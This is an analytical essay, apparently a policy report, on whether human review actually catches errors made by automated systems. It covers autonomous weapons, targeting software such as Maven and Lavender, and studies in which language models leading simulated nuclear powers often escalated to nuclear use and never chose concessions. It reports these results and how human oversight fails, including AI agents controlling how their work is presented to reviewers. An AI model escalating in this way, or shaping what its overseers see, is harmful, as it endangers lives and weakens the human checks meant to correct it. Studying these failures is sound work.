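Green argues that a weak check can be worse than none. The policies he surveys take three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can get round them by having a clerk click "approve". Others give officials discretion to overrule the machine, but officials often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, while judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode advice to release defendants. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They rely on explanations and transparency, which in experiments have often failed to help people spot errors.

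Green also argues that these policies legitimise bad systems. A legislature that would have rejected an error-prone algorithm accepts it because a person will make the final decision. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little power over it, instead of on the managers who bought it. Green says that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to overrule it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

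Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) add in *Humanwashing* that a token reviewer can deprive people of legal protection. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company may avoid them by adding a person to the process.

The strength of the second charge depends on whether the agency would have used the algorithm without the promise of human review. If it would have, even a mediocre reviewer may reduce the harm, as long as she passes the test in the delegation rule. If the algorithm was approved because of that promise, its harm is partly a result of the promise.

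Defenders of oversight reply that it works when reviewers have time, independent information, authority and practice. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, similarly require that people understand how the system reaches its decisions and have enough time to make an informed choice, and that the system carry out their corrections. Green himself cites a favourable case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. The staff could consult the allegations as well as the score.

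This reply is right, but few of the policies Green surveyed require those conditions. He would keep human review but make agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that their form of oversight works, and submit that evidence for public approval. The remaining dispute is about who has to prove that oversight works, and it seems fair to put that burden on the organisation that relies on it.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

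The most popular remedy, giving people more information about the machine's answer, has a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In a randomised study that *AI Consilium* cites, visual explanations did not stop biased advice from lowering clinicians' accuracy.

Citations can even lead people to accept a machine's mistakes. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when doctors started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer. If at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because nobody assigned the citations at random, CORA's more persuasive errors may simply have come with more persuasive sources.

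A better display of an agent's work can save people time without making their checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

General training in AI has had mixed results. West Point's cadets did well, but Sánchez reports that a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but doctors working with the AI still didn't reliably beat the AI alone.

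Planted errors look more promising, though the evidence is thin. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. Dissanayake and colleagues' study suggests that the effect of such a reminder might not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task whose defect visibly failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The effect of telling people how they did may last longer. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain.

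Measuring how often reviewers catch errors also takes less work with planted errors than with natural ones. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 40% and 60%. An auditor would have to re-examine about 10,000 randomly chosen cases to find 100 natural errors from a machine that is wrong 1% of the time. Random audits are still necessary, because people can't plant kinds of errors they haven't thought of. The auditor should judge each case without seeing the machine's answer, or she may repeat the reviewer's mistake.

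### Where a real check is likeliest

To catch a machine's mistakes, a reviewer must be able to do the task without the machine, have time to do so when something looks wrong, and have access to evidence the machine did not select. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) stresses the need for independent evidence because AI agents usually control how their work is presented to people. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop reading what they approve. The reviewer must therefore have few enough cases to think about each one. Her refusals must take effect, and she must not be penalized for slowing things down. Someone must also measure how many errors she catches, since her confidence is a poor guide.

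Control rooms can meet most of these conditions. Operators in a power station or chemical plant have separate instruments, rehearse failures in simulators and can often shut the process down safely while they investigate. Their main difficulty is staying attentive through the long, quiet shifts that Bainbridge described. Simulator training helps less with this than with skill.

Clinics vary more. A doctor can question the patient or order another test, and has the professional standing to disagree with software. Radiologists can look at the scan itself. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, they found more cancers with AI support than without. But a doctor may have only minutes for each patient, and may never learn which of her decisions were wrong.

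Command posts are the least likely to catch a machine's mistakes, at least during fast operations. Armed forces buy decision-support software largely to save time, and Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran it brought information to senior US commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The officer who approves a strike may see only what the software has drawn from the same sensors, and may never find out if the target was wrong. Habit can also weaken the check, as in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, when crews' established practice favoured the automatic settings. Staff planning an attack on a fixed building can spend days comparing sources, and a lawyer can object, but an officer with two minutes to approve a strike on a moving vehicle has little time for either.

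## Which weapons already choose and attack targets on their own?

Weapons that meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous have been in service since about 1980. Navies have relied on guns that fire by themselves for most of that time with little public objection, but reports of drones that hunt soldiers by themselves have led to calls for a ban. The definition covers both, so it is not enough to explain why people accept the guns but dispute the drones.

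### Defending a ship or a base

The Phalanx gun is among the least disputed of these weapons. Its radar tracks both the target and the gun's own bullets, so the computer can correct its aim during a burst. The gun reaches roughly a mile, which a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in about five seconds. That leaves an officer no time to study the radar picture and give an order. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces that had come within about a mile of the ship. A land version protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its rounds explode in mid-air so they don't fall on people living nearby.

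Crews want automatic fire for its speed, but other people accept it because of what the gun shoots at and where. Few things other than a missile fly low and fast straight at a warship, and the gun can only hit targets close to the ship. The crew are on board, know which ships and aircraft are nearby, and can switch the gun to manual.

Those conditions can fail. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett locked onto chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. Some of the bullets hit the Missouri, though nobody died. The chaff met the gun's targeting criteria, which did not take into account what lay beyond the target.

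Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, covers a far larger area. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, explains that crews program its automatic functions with if-then rules called doctrine statements. The rules sort each object on the radar by its position, altitude, speed, course and transponder reply. A crew might, for example, tell the system to treat any fast, low, inbound object that gives no friendly reply as hostile. Aegis can then calculate an intercept, pick a weapon and launch it without further input. The crew should update the rules whenever the ship enters a region with different threats.

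In practice the Navy puts a person between detection and launch, and backs this up with a keyed switch that disables the launchers. In interviews with Aegis operators, Montgomery heard two explanations, that the decision to use lethal force belongs to the commanding officer and that crews don't trust the system enough, partly because they don't fully understand how the rules interact. Near a coast or in turbulent air, the radar can also show false objects and miss real ones.

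Montgomery, a Navy commander, thinks this caution has become dangerous. The paper opens with an imagined attack in the South China Sea, in which a destroyer set to wait for permission has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds. But the scenario supports Montgomery's argument only for the day of the attack. On every other day, the system would be tracking airliners and friendly aircraft, and the delegation rule favours review when real threats are that rare. Aegis also needs more caution than Phalanx because its missiles can destroy an aircraft many miles away that would never have come near the ship.

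### How Patriot shot down two allied aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system defends ground targets against missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where objects are easier to confuse, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through every step.

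During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado had just begun its descent on the way back to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it appeared to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

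The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, and most of them had arisen before the crew saw anything:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query, which the coalition's aircraft also used.
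- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.
- Training had taught the crew to fire early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

The remaining factors were the rules of engagement, air route planning, and misleading instructions for aircraft without a working transponder. A separate US inquiry, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found no negligence.

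Montgomery describes Patriot in 2003 as a system that ran by itself under human supervision. In the British account, however, the crew launched the missile. The inquiry blames "autonomous" operation, but uses the word to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. Having a person in the loop made little difference to this shot, because the crew had only the computer's label and the lack of a reply to go on.

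After this accident, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone set the launchers to ready, which was meant to give commanders a second look. On 2 April, the date The Register (2004) gives, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's aircraft.

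The new safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned in a 1992 paper about overreliance on the automatic mode, and the Army afterwards cut its crews' training and experience. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

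The Defense Science Board (2005) nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot fired on an aircraft in only about one sortie in 20,000, but these attacks on allies still made up two of its eleven engagements. The board blamed unreliable identification equipment, poor links between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation, which suited heavier missile attacks than Iraq's.

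The board recommended giving operators more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing similarly told units to run Patriot manually. The delegation rule suggests that this would have been hard to do well. With nine true alarms for every two false ones, and assuming that a missed missile does as much harm as a lost aircraft, a reviewer helps only if she is at least 4.5 times as likely to block a false alarm as a true one. A crew with a minute to decide and no other source of information probably wouldn't manage that. The board's other proposals, to repair the identification equipment and give returning aircraft safe corridors, look better because they reduce false alarms without delaying shots at real missiles.

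The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, instead barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was defending.

### What the crew of the Vincennes misread

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes, which carried Aegis, was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. As Montgomery recounts, Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's civilian transponder code and steady climb, but the crew attributed a military code to it and misreported its altitude. When it didn't answer their radio calls, they classified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain, who was occupied with the speedboats, decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning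 of the possible threat. All 290 people on the airliner died.

Montgomery argues that the victims might have lived if the crew had relied on the machine. Relying on the data on the crew's screens might have saved them, but Aegis might still have fired in automatic mode. That would have depended on the rules the crew set, and people who expect an attack may write broad rules, as Patriot's programmers did.

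The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, correctly decided that the aircraft was no threat, even though the frigate had a less advanced radar than the ship that fired. A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner or the Tornado, because people approved both shots.

### Taking the controls from a pilot

The US Air Force also lets software take control from a pilot, though only to save the aircraft. In 2014 it began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in its F-16s. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

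By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of its dive. The evidence for this rescue is strong because the flight data show both the dive and the lack of any response from the pilot. Some of the other rescues are less certain, since a distracted pilot might have recovered without help.

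Pilots had good reason to fear a system that could take the controls during a fight, so the designers ranked preventing crashes third, behind doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system pulls up only at almost the last moment, when a competent pilot who was awake would normally have done so already. Its task is also much easier than a weapon's, because the ground doesn't move and isn't camouflaged, and a needless pull-up rarely harms anyone.

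### Weapons that search for a target

A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches for radar signals and attacks their source without an operator's approval. Its targets are as narrowly defined as those of Phalanx, and a family car doesn't emit the signals of an air-defence radar. But it can search for hours over a wide area, far from its launch crew, and it can't detect whether the radar is beside a hospital.

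Most of the autonomy in Ukraine's drone war is more limited. In terminal guidance, an operator picks out a vehicle on the drone's video feed, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch even if the connection drops. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently both sides used machine vision at scale only for this final stage.

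Jamming gives both armies a reason to automate more of a drone's flight. An ordinary drone needs a continuous link to its operator, which electronic interference, hills or distance can cut. A drone whose software can handle more of the flight can lose that link earlier and still hit a target. Autonomy also saves labour. CSIS estimates that a single strike by a small piloted drone takes three to six people, while drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides.

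Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, although the cable limits their range and can snag. The cable lets an operator keep watching the target and turn the drone away. Jamming makes autonomy useful, but it also prevents a supervising operator from stopping an attack, because a drone without a link can't receive orders.

### The report from Bakhmut

*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice from the Oxford Internet Institute, is about a New Scientist article of the same title published on 10 June 2026. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said that two years earlier Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode", in which they had no link to an operator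 and would attack whatever they recognised as a target in the area.

Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports from the same interview that nobody could watch the attack because the drones sent back no video. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This evidence is thin because it comes from one man who sells such technology, and a survey of bodies after a battle can't show which weapon killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't. Retellings have nonetheless presented the story with more certainty. In November, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece calling for a treaty, stated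 as fact that the swarm had killed at least two combatants.

It is also uncertain whether this was the first such killing. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones able to attack without a data link had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating on their own.

The accounts also differ on what Ukraine prohibits. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI in the final stage of interception, which would rule out the terminal guidance both armies routinely use. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which is more plausible. In July, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. But in October, Radio Slobodna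 Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reported that Ukrainian military officials still say that people decide on lethal force.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the Russian case is better. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had chosen its own target. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this and similar drones.

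Meduza sets out their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell these in Russia, but they are available from resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). In the computer's unencrypted memory, investigators found images of the terrain for navigation and code that they said showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise. They believe an operator programmed it to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and pick out a target there by itself, such as a propane tank.

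Of these findings, only the code bears on whether the drone selected a target, and the public has only an account from one side in the war of what the code contains. The missing antenna shows that nobody could intervene, but that is also true of an old cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

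The drone apparently did not choose to attack those people either. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, says that it crashed into a wall and the wreckage killed them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. On both accounts, a navigation error caused the deaths. A piloted drone could have hit the same wall, though a pilot might have seen the wall or the people in time to turn away.

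The drone may not even have been autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. If the operator selected the tanks at that station and the software only chose which one to hit, a lawyer could argue that the tanks were a "specific target group" and that the drone was semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any tank it recognised along the way, it was clearly autonomous.

### What "fully autonomous" means

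CSIS writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and, later in the same paper, that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true only if the second sets a lower standard. Much of the wider disagreement has the same cause:

| Meaning of autonomy | Who uses it | Has anyone fielded it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selects and engages targets after activation, even if a person can stop it | The Pentagon's directive | Yes, for decades: Phalanx and Harpy |
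| Makes the final choice of target with no human input, at a place an operator has set | Meduza, on the Russian drones | Probably, in Russian combat tests since May 2026 |
| Searches an area and kills people it finds, with no oversight | Small Wars Journal, on the 2024 test | One unconfirmed report |
| Receives only a goal, then plans its route, finds a target and chooses how to strike | CSIS, on "end-to-end" autonomy | No, though CSIS says Russia has come closest |

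CSIS cites Russia's V2U drone as its example of a fully autonomous system, but says it falls short of end-to-end autonomy. None of the sources shows that either army makes large-scale use of drones that choose their own targets. But the equipment is cheap and the skills are spreading. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic caught freelancers misusing its model, including Russians working on an autonomous swarm of attack drones.

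### Where acceptance ends

One of the exemptions from senior approval in the Pentagon's directive comes close to describing what the accepted systems have in common. It covers weapons, such as Phalanx, that an operator supervises, that attack objects rather than people, and that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A drone that searches a field for soldiers would not qualify, because it meets none of these conditions.

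The Patriot accidents show that a defensive purpose is not enough to justify letting a weapon act on its own. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) instead judges autonomous weapons by where they are used. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and once authorised fire on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, acknowledges that people are unreliable too. The article accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. This distinction is a good guide for ground combat but understates the risk in the air. The airspace over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft, and the airliner shot down over the Gulf in 1988 was flying its normal route. A better test is how many harmless things within the weapon's reach could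 be mistaken for a target.

Many harmless people and vehicles look like soldiers and military trucks. A wounded or surrendering soldier may also look much like one who is fighting, and a soldier may be wounded or surrender after the weapon is launched. Fewer harmless objects look like incoming missiles, and missiles can't surrender. After a ship fires in self-defense, its crew has recordings and witnesses to show what it hit, whereas a drone without a communications link may leave only wreckage in enemy territory. Without such records, nobody can measure how often the drone attacks the wrong target.

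By this standard, the case for autonomy is stronger for drones that hunt other drones than for drones that hunt people, as long as the interceptors stay in airspace without friendly or civilian aircraft. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that Kokhanovskyy was building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. The battery would still need a person at the last step, which is more human control than he described for the quadcopters sent to kill soldiers.

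## How far should machines shape targeting, escalation and nuclear decisions?

Decision-support software leaves the final decision to an officer, but it can determine the outcome beforehand by controlling which targets she sees and how each one is labelled. Armed forces already use such software to plan air strikes. Language models could play a similar role in a nuclear crisis by drafting the assessments leaders read and the options they choose from.

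### How software builds a target list

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds. The Pentagon started the underlying project in 2017 and, as CSIS reports, made the software a formal programme in March 2026. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes how it works. Maven takes in video, images, radar and radio signals from more than 150 kinds of sensor. Image-recognition software finds people, vehicles and equipment, sorts them by type and attaches coordinates. Maven proposes targets from these detections, and another program recommends a weapon for each. Operators click to approve or reject the targets, rank them and send orders to the weapons, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

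Commanders like Maven because it is fast. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Sandboxx writes that Maven can already nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, though nominating a target involves much less than deciding on it.

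Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are for recognising objects, so they don't show how many strikes hit the wrong target. An analyst may correct a wrong label, and the software may well have improved since. But the comparison with the 2003 cell measures staffing and speed, with no matching figure for wrong targets.

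### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has acknowledged Gospel, one of its two best-known targeting systems. In November 2023 the army described it on its website as a tool that uses recent intelligence to recommend targets, which an analyst then checks. The targets are reportedly mainly buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that year that the army had once found 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day.

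The other system, Lavender, reportedly identifies people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an account from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The army allowed wide use of the list after staff checked a few hundred names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. Officers then spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male, so the check would not catch a man marked by mistake.

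The army denied this, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't inspect the system to check either account, so the 10% error rate is an allegation by insiders. If it is correct, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it. The error rate also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant, since a broader definition would make more of the names "correct".

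### Minutes per target

The average number of minutes available for each target is 60 times the number of reviewers on duty, divided by the number of targets per hour. The table's middle column uses the 5,000 targets a day that Hvylya reports for the US military, up from 100.

| Reviewers on duty | 40 targets an hour | 5,000 a day (208 an hour) | 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 18 seconds |
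| 20 | 30 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 500 | 12.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 30 minutes |

If all 20 people in the 18th Airborne's cell did nothing but review 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds. With only five people reviewing, that would fall to 18 seconds, close to what the Israeli officers described. Giving each decision half an hour would take 500 reviewers, which would cancel much of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

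Giving some targets less time than others is sensible only if the dangerous mistakes are among the cases that look difficult. Suppose 20 reviewers reject 900 of the 1,000 targets after ten seconds each. That takes 150 of their 1,200 minutes and leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. But a building that the database has wrongly listed as a military base for years looks like an easy approval, so it might not get the extra time.

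Approval becomes nominal when a competent reviewer has too little time to find a reason to refuse. The time she needs depends on the error. With a clear picture, she might see within five seconds that a supposed tank is a bus, but finding out that a building changed hands ten years ago could take an hour. When she has too little time to catch a kind of error, c in the delegation rule (the share of wrong targets she blocks) falls towards zero for that kind, however conscientious she is. Automation bias lowers c further.

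Armed forces could measure this by planting known schools and clinics in the target lists for exercises run at wartime speed. Commanders could then cap the number of targets per hour at what their reviewers can handle, even if the software can produce more. Training is a less convincing safeguard. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, describes plans for a standard eight-hour operator course, which is enough to learn the controls but probably not to learn where the recommendations go wrong.

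### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

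A preliminary US military inquiry also found that American forces were probably responsible and, according to Just Security, traced the error to old data. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building a military target because it was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that the school acquired its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds between 2013 and 2016. The evidence is strongest for American responsibility and the outdated record.

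The evidence about Maven's role comes from anonymous sources. In September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day of attacks. According to EconoTimes' summary, they also said that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters for the region, trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) adds that some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but that the information never reached the main targeting database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites a CNN report in which three sources said that the targeting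 platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, which people ignored for "expediency".

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports instead that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while planners would have selected a fixed base like the one at Minab in advance. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the headline suggests. People left a wrong entry in a database, but software could still have presented it as fresh analysis to staff who had little time to question it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Bloomberg's report is consistent with that, but that person could have approved the strike without anyone examining the site.

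Central Command received the investigators' findings in April, according to KEYT. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress were demanding the findings. The Pentagon had still not published them on 23 October. The legal judgments don't depend on how much the software contributed. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the strike violated the laws of war because the military had not taken all feasible precautions, and the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime.

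The reviewer needed a recent picture or a map. Extra time spent rereading the same database would not have saved the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This is a better use of automation than producing target lists faster, because the software can delay a strike but not start one. For a fixed building chosen in advance, a mistaken hold usually does little harm. The reported alerts at Minab suggest that the hold should stay in place until somebody enters new evidence, since people in a hurry can dismiss a warning.

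### Language models in simulated crises

An AI system that advises leaders in a crisis can influence whether there is a war, which is a larger decision than any single strike on a target list. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues warned in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that leaders might carry out a model's proposals with little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge. In their experiment, five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, governed invented countries that could trade, send messages, mount cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

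*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and some actions escalated by accident without the opponent knowing the escalation was unintended.

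In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, including threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose severe but lesser actions, which the game's accident rule escalated to all-out war.

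GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the study can't separate the two effects. Still, testing a model only in calm conditions could miss changes like these.

These figures are poor estimates of what would happen in a real crisis. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are few and the scenarios artificial. The scoring is a bigger problem, because whichever side takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game. The models can also see the results of earlier turns. Nobody dies when a model uses a weapon, and one that escalates under these rules may simply be playing well.

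Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) removed the scoring in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and asked which of a fixed set of actions a named country should take. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

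Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If a model had an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use at each choice, it would do so at least once in nearly half of such games. The scoring and the tendency of each strike to lead to another probably explain much of the rest.

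The instability of the answers is the more useful result for a government. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42%. An official who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and not know that asking again might reverse it. Nuclear options also made up 31% of answers for North Korea but 10% for the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. A difference due to language is harder to defend, yet Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) as finding that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

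Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their study can't show that the models are more reckless or less consistent than a national security staff. An earlier US-China wargame they cite did include experts and found that models can be more aggressive. But no experiment described here gave a model's advice to officials with real responsibility, who might ignore it.

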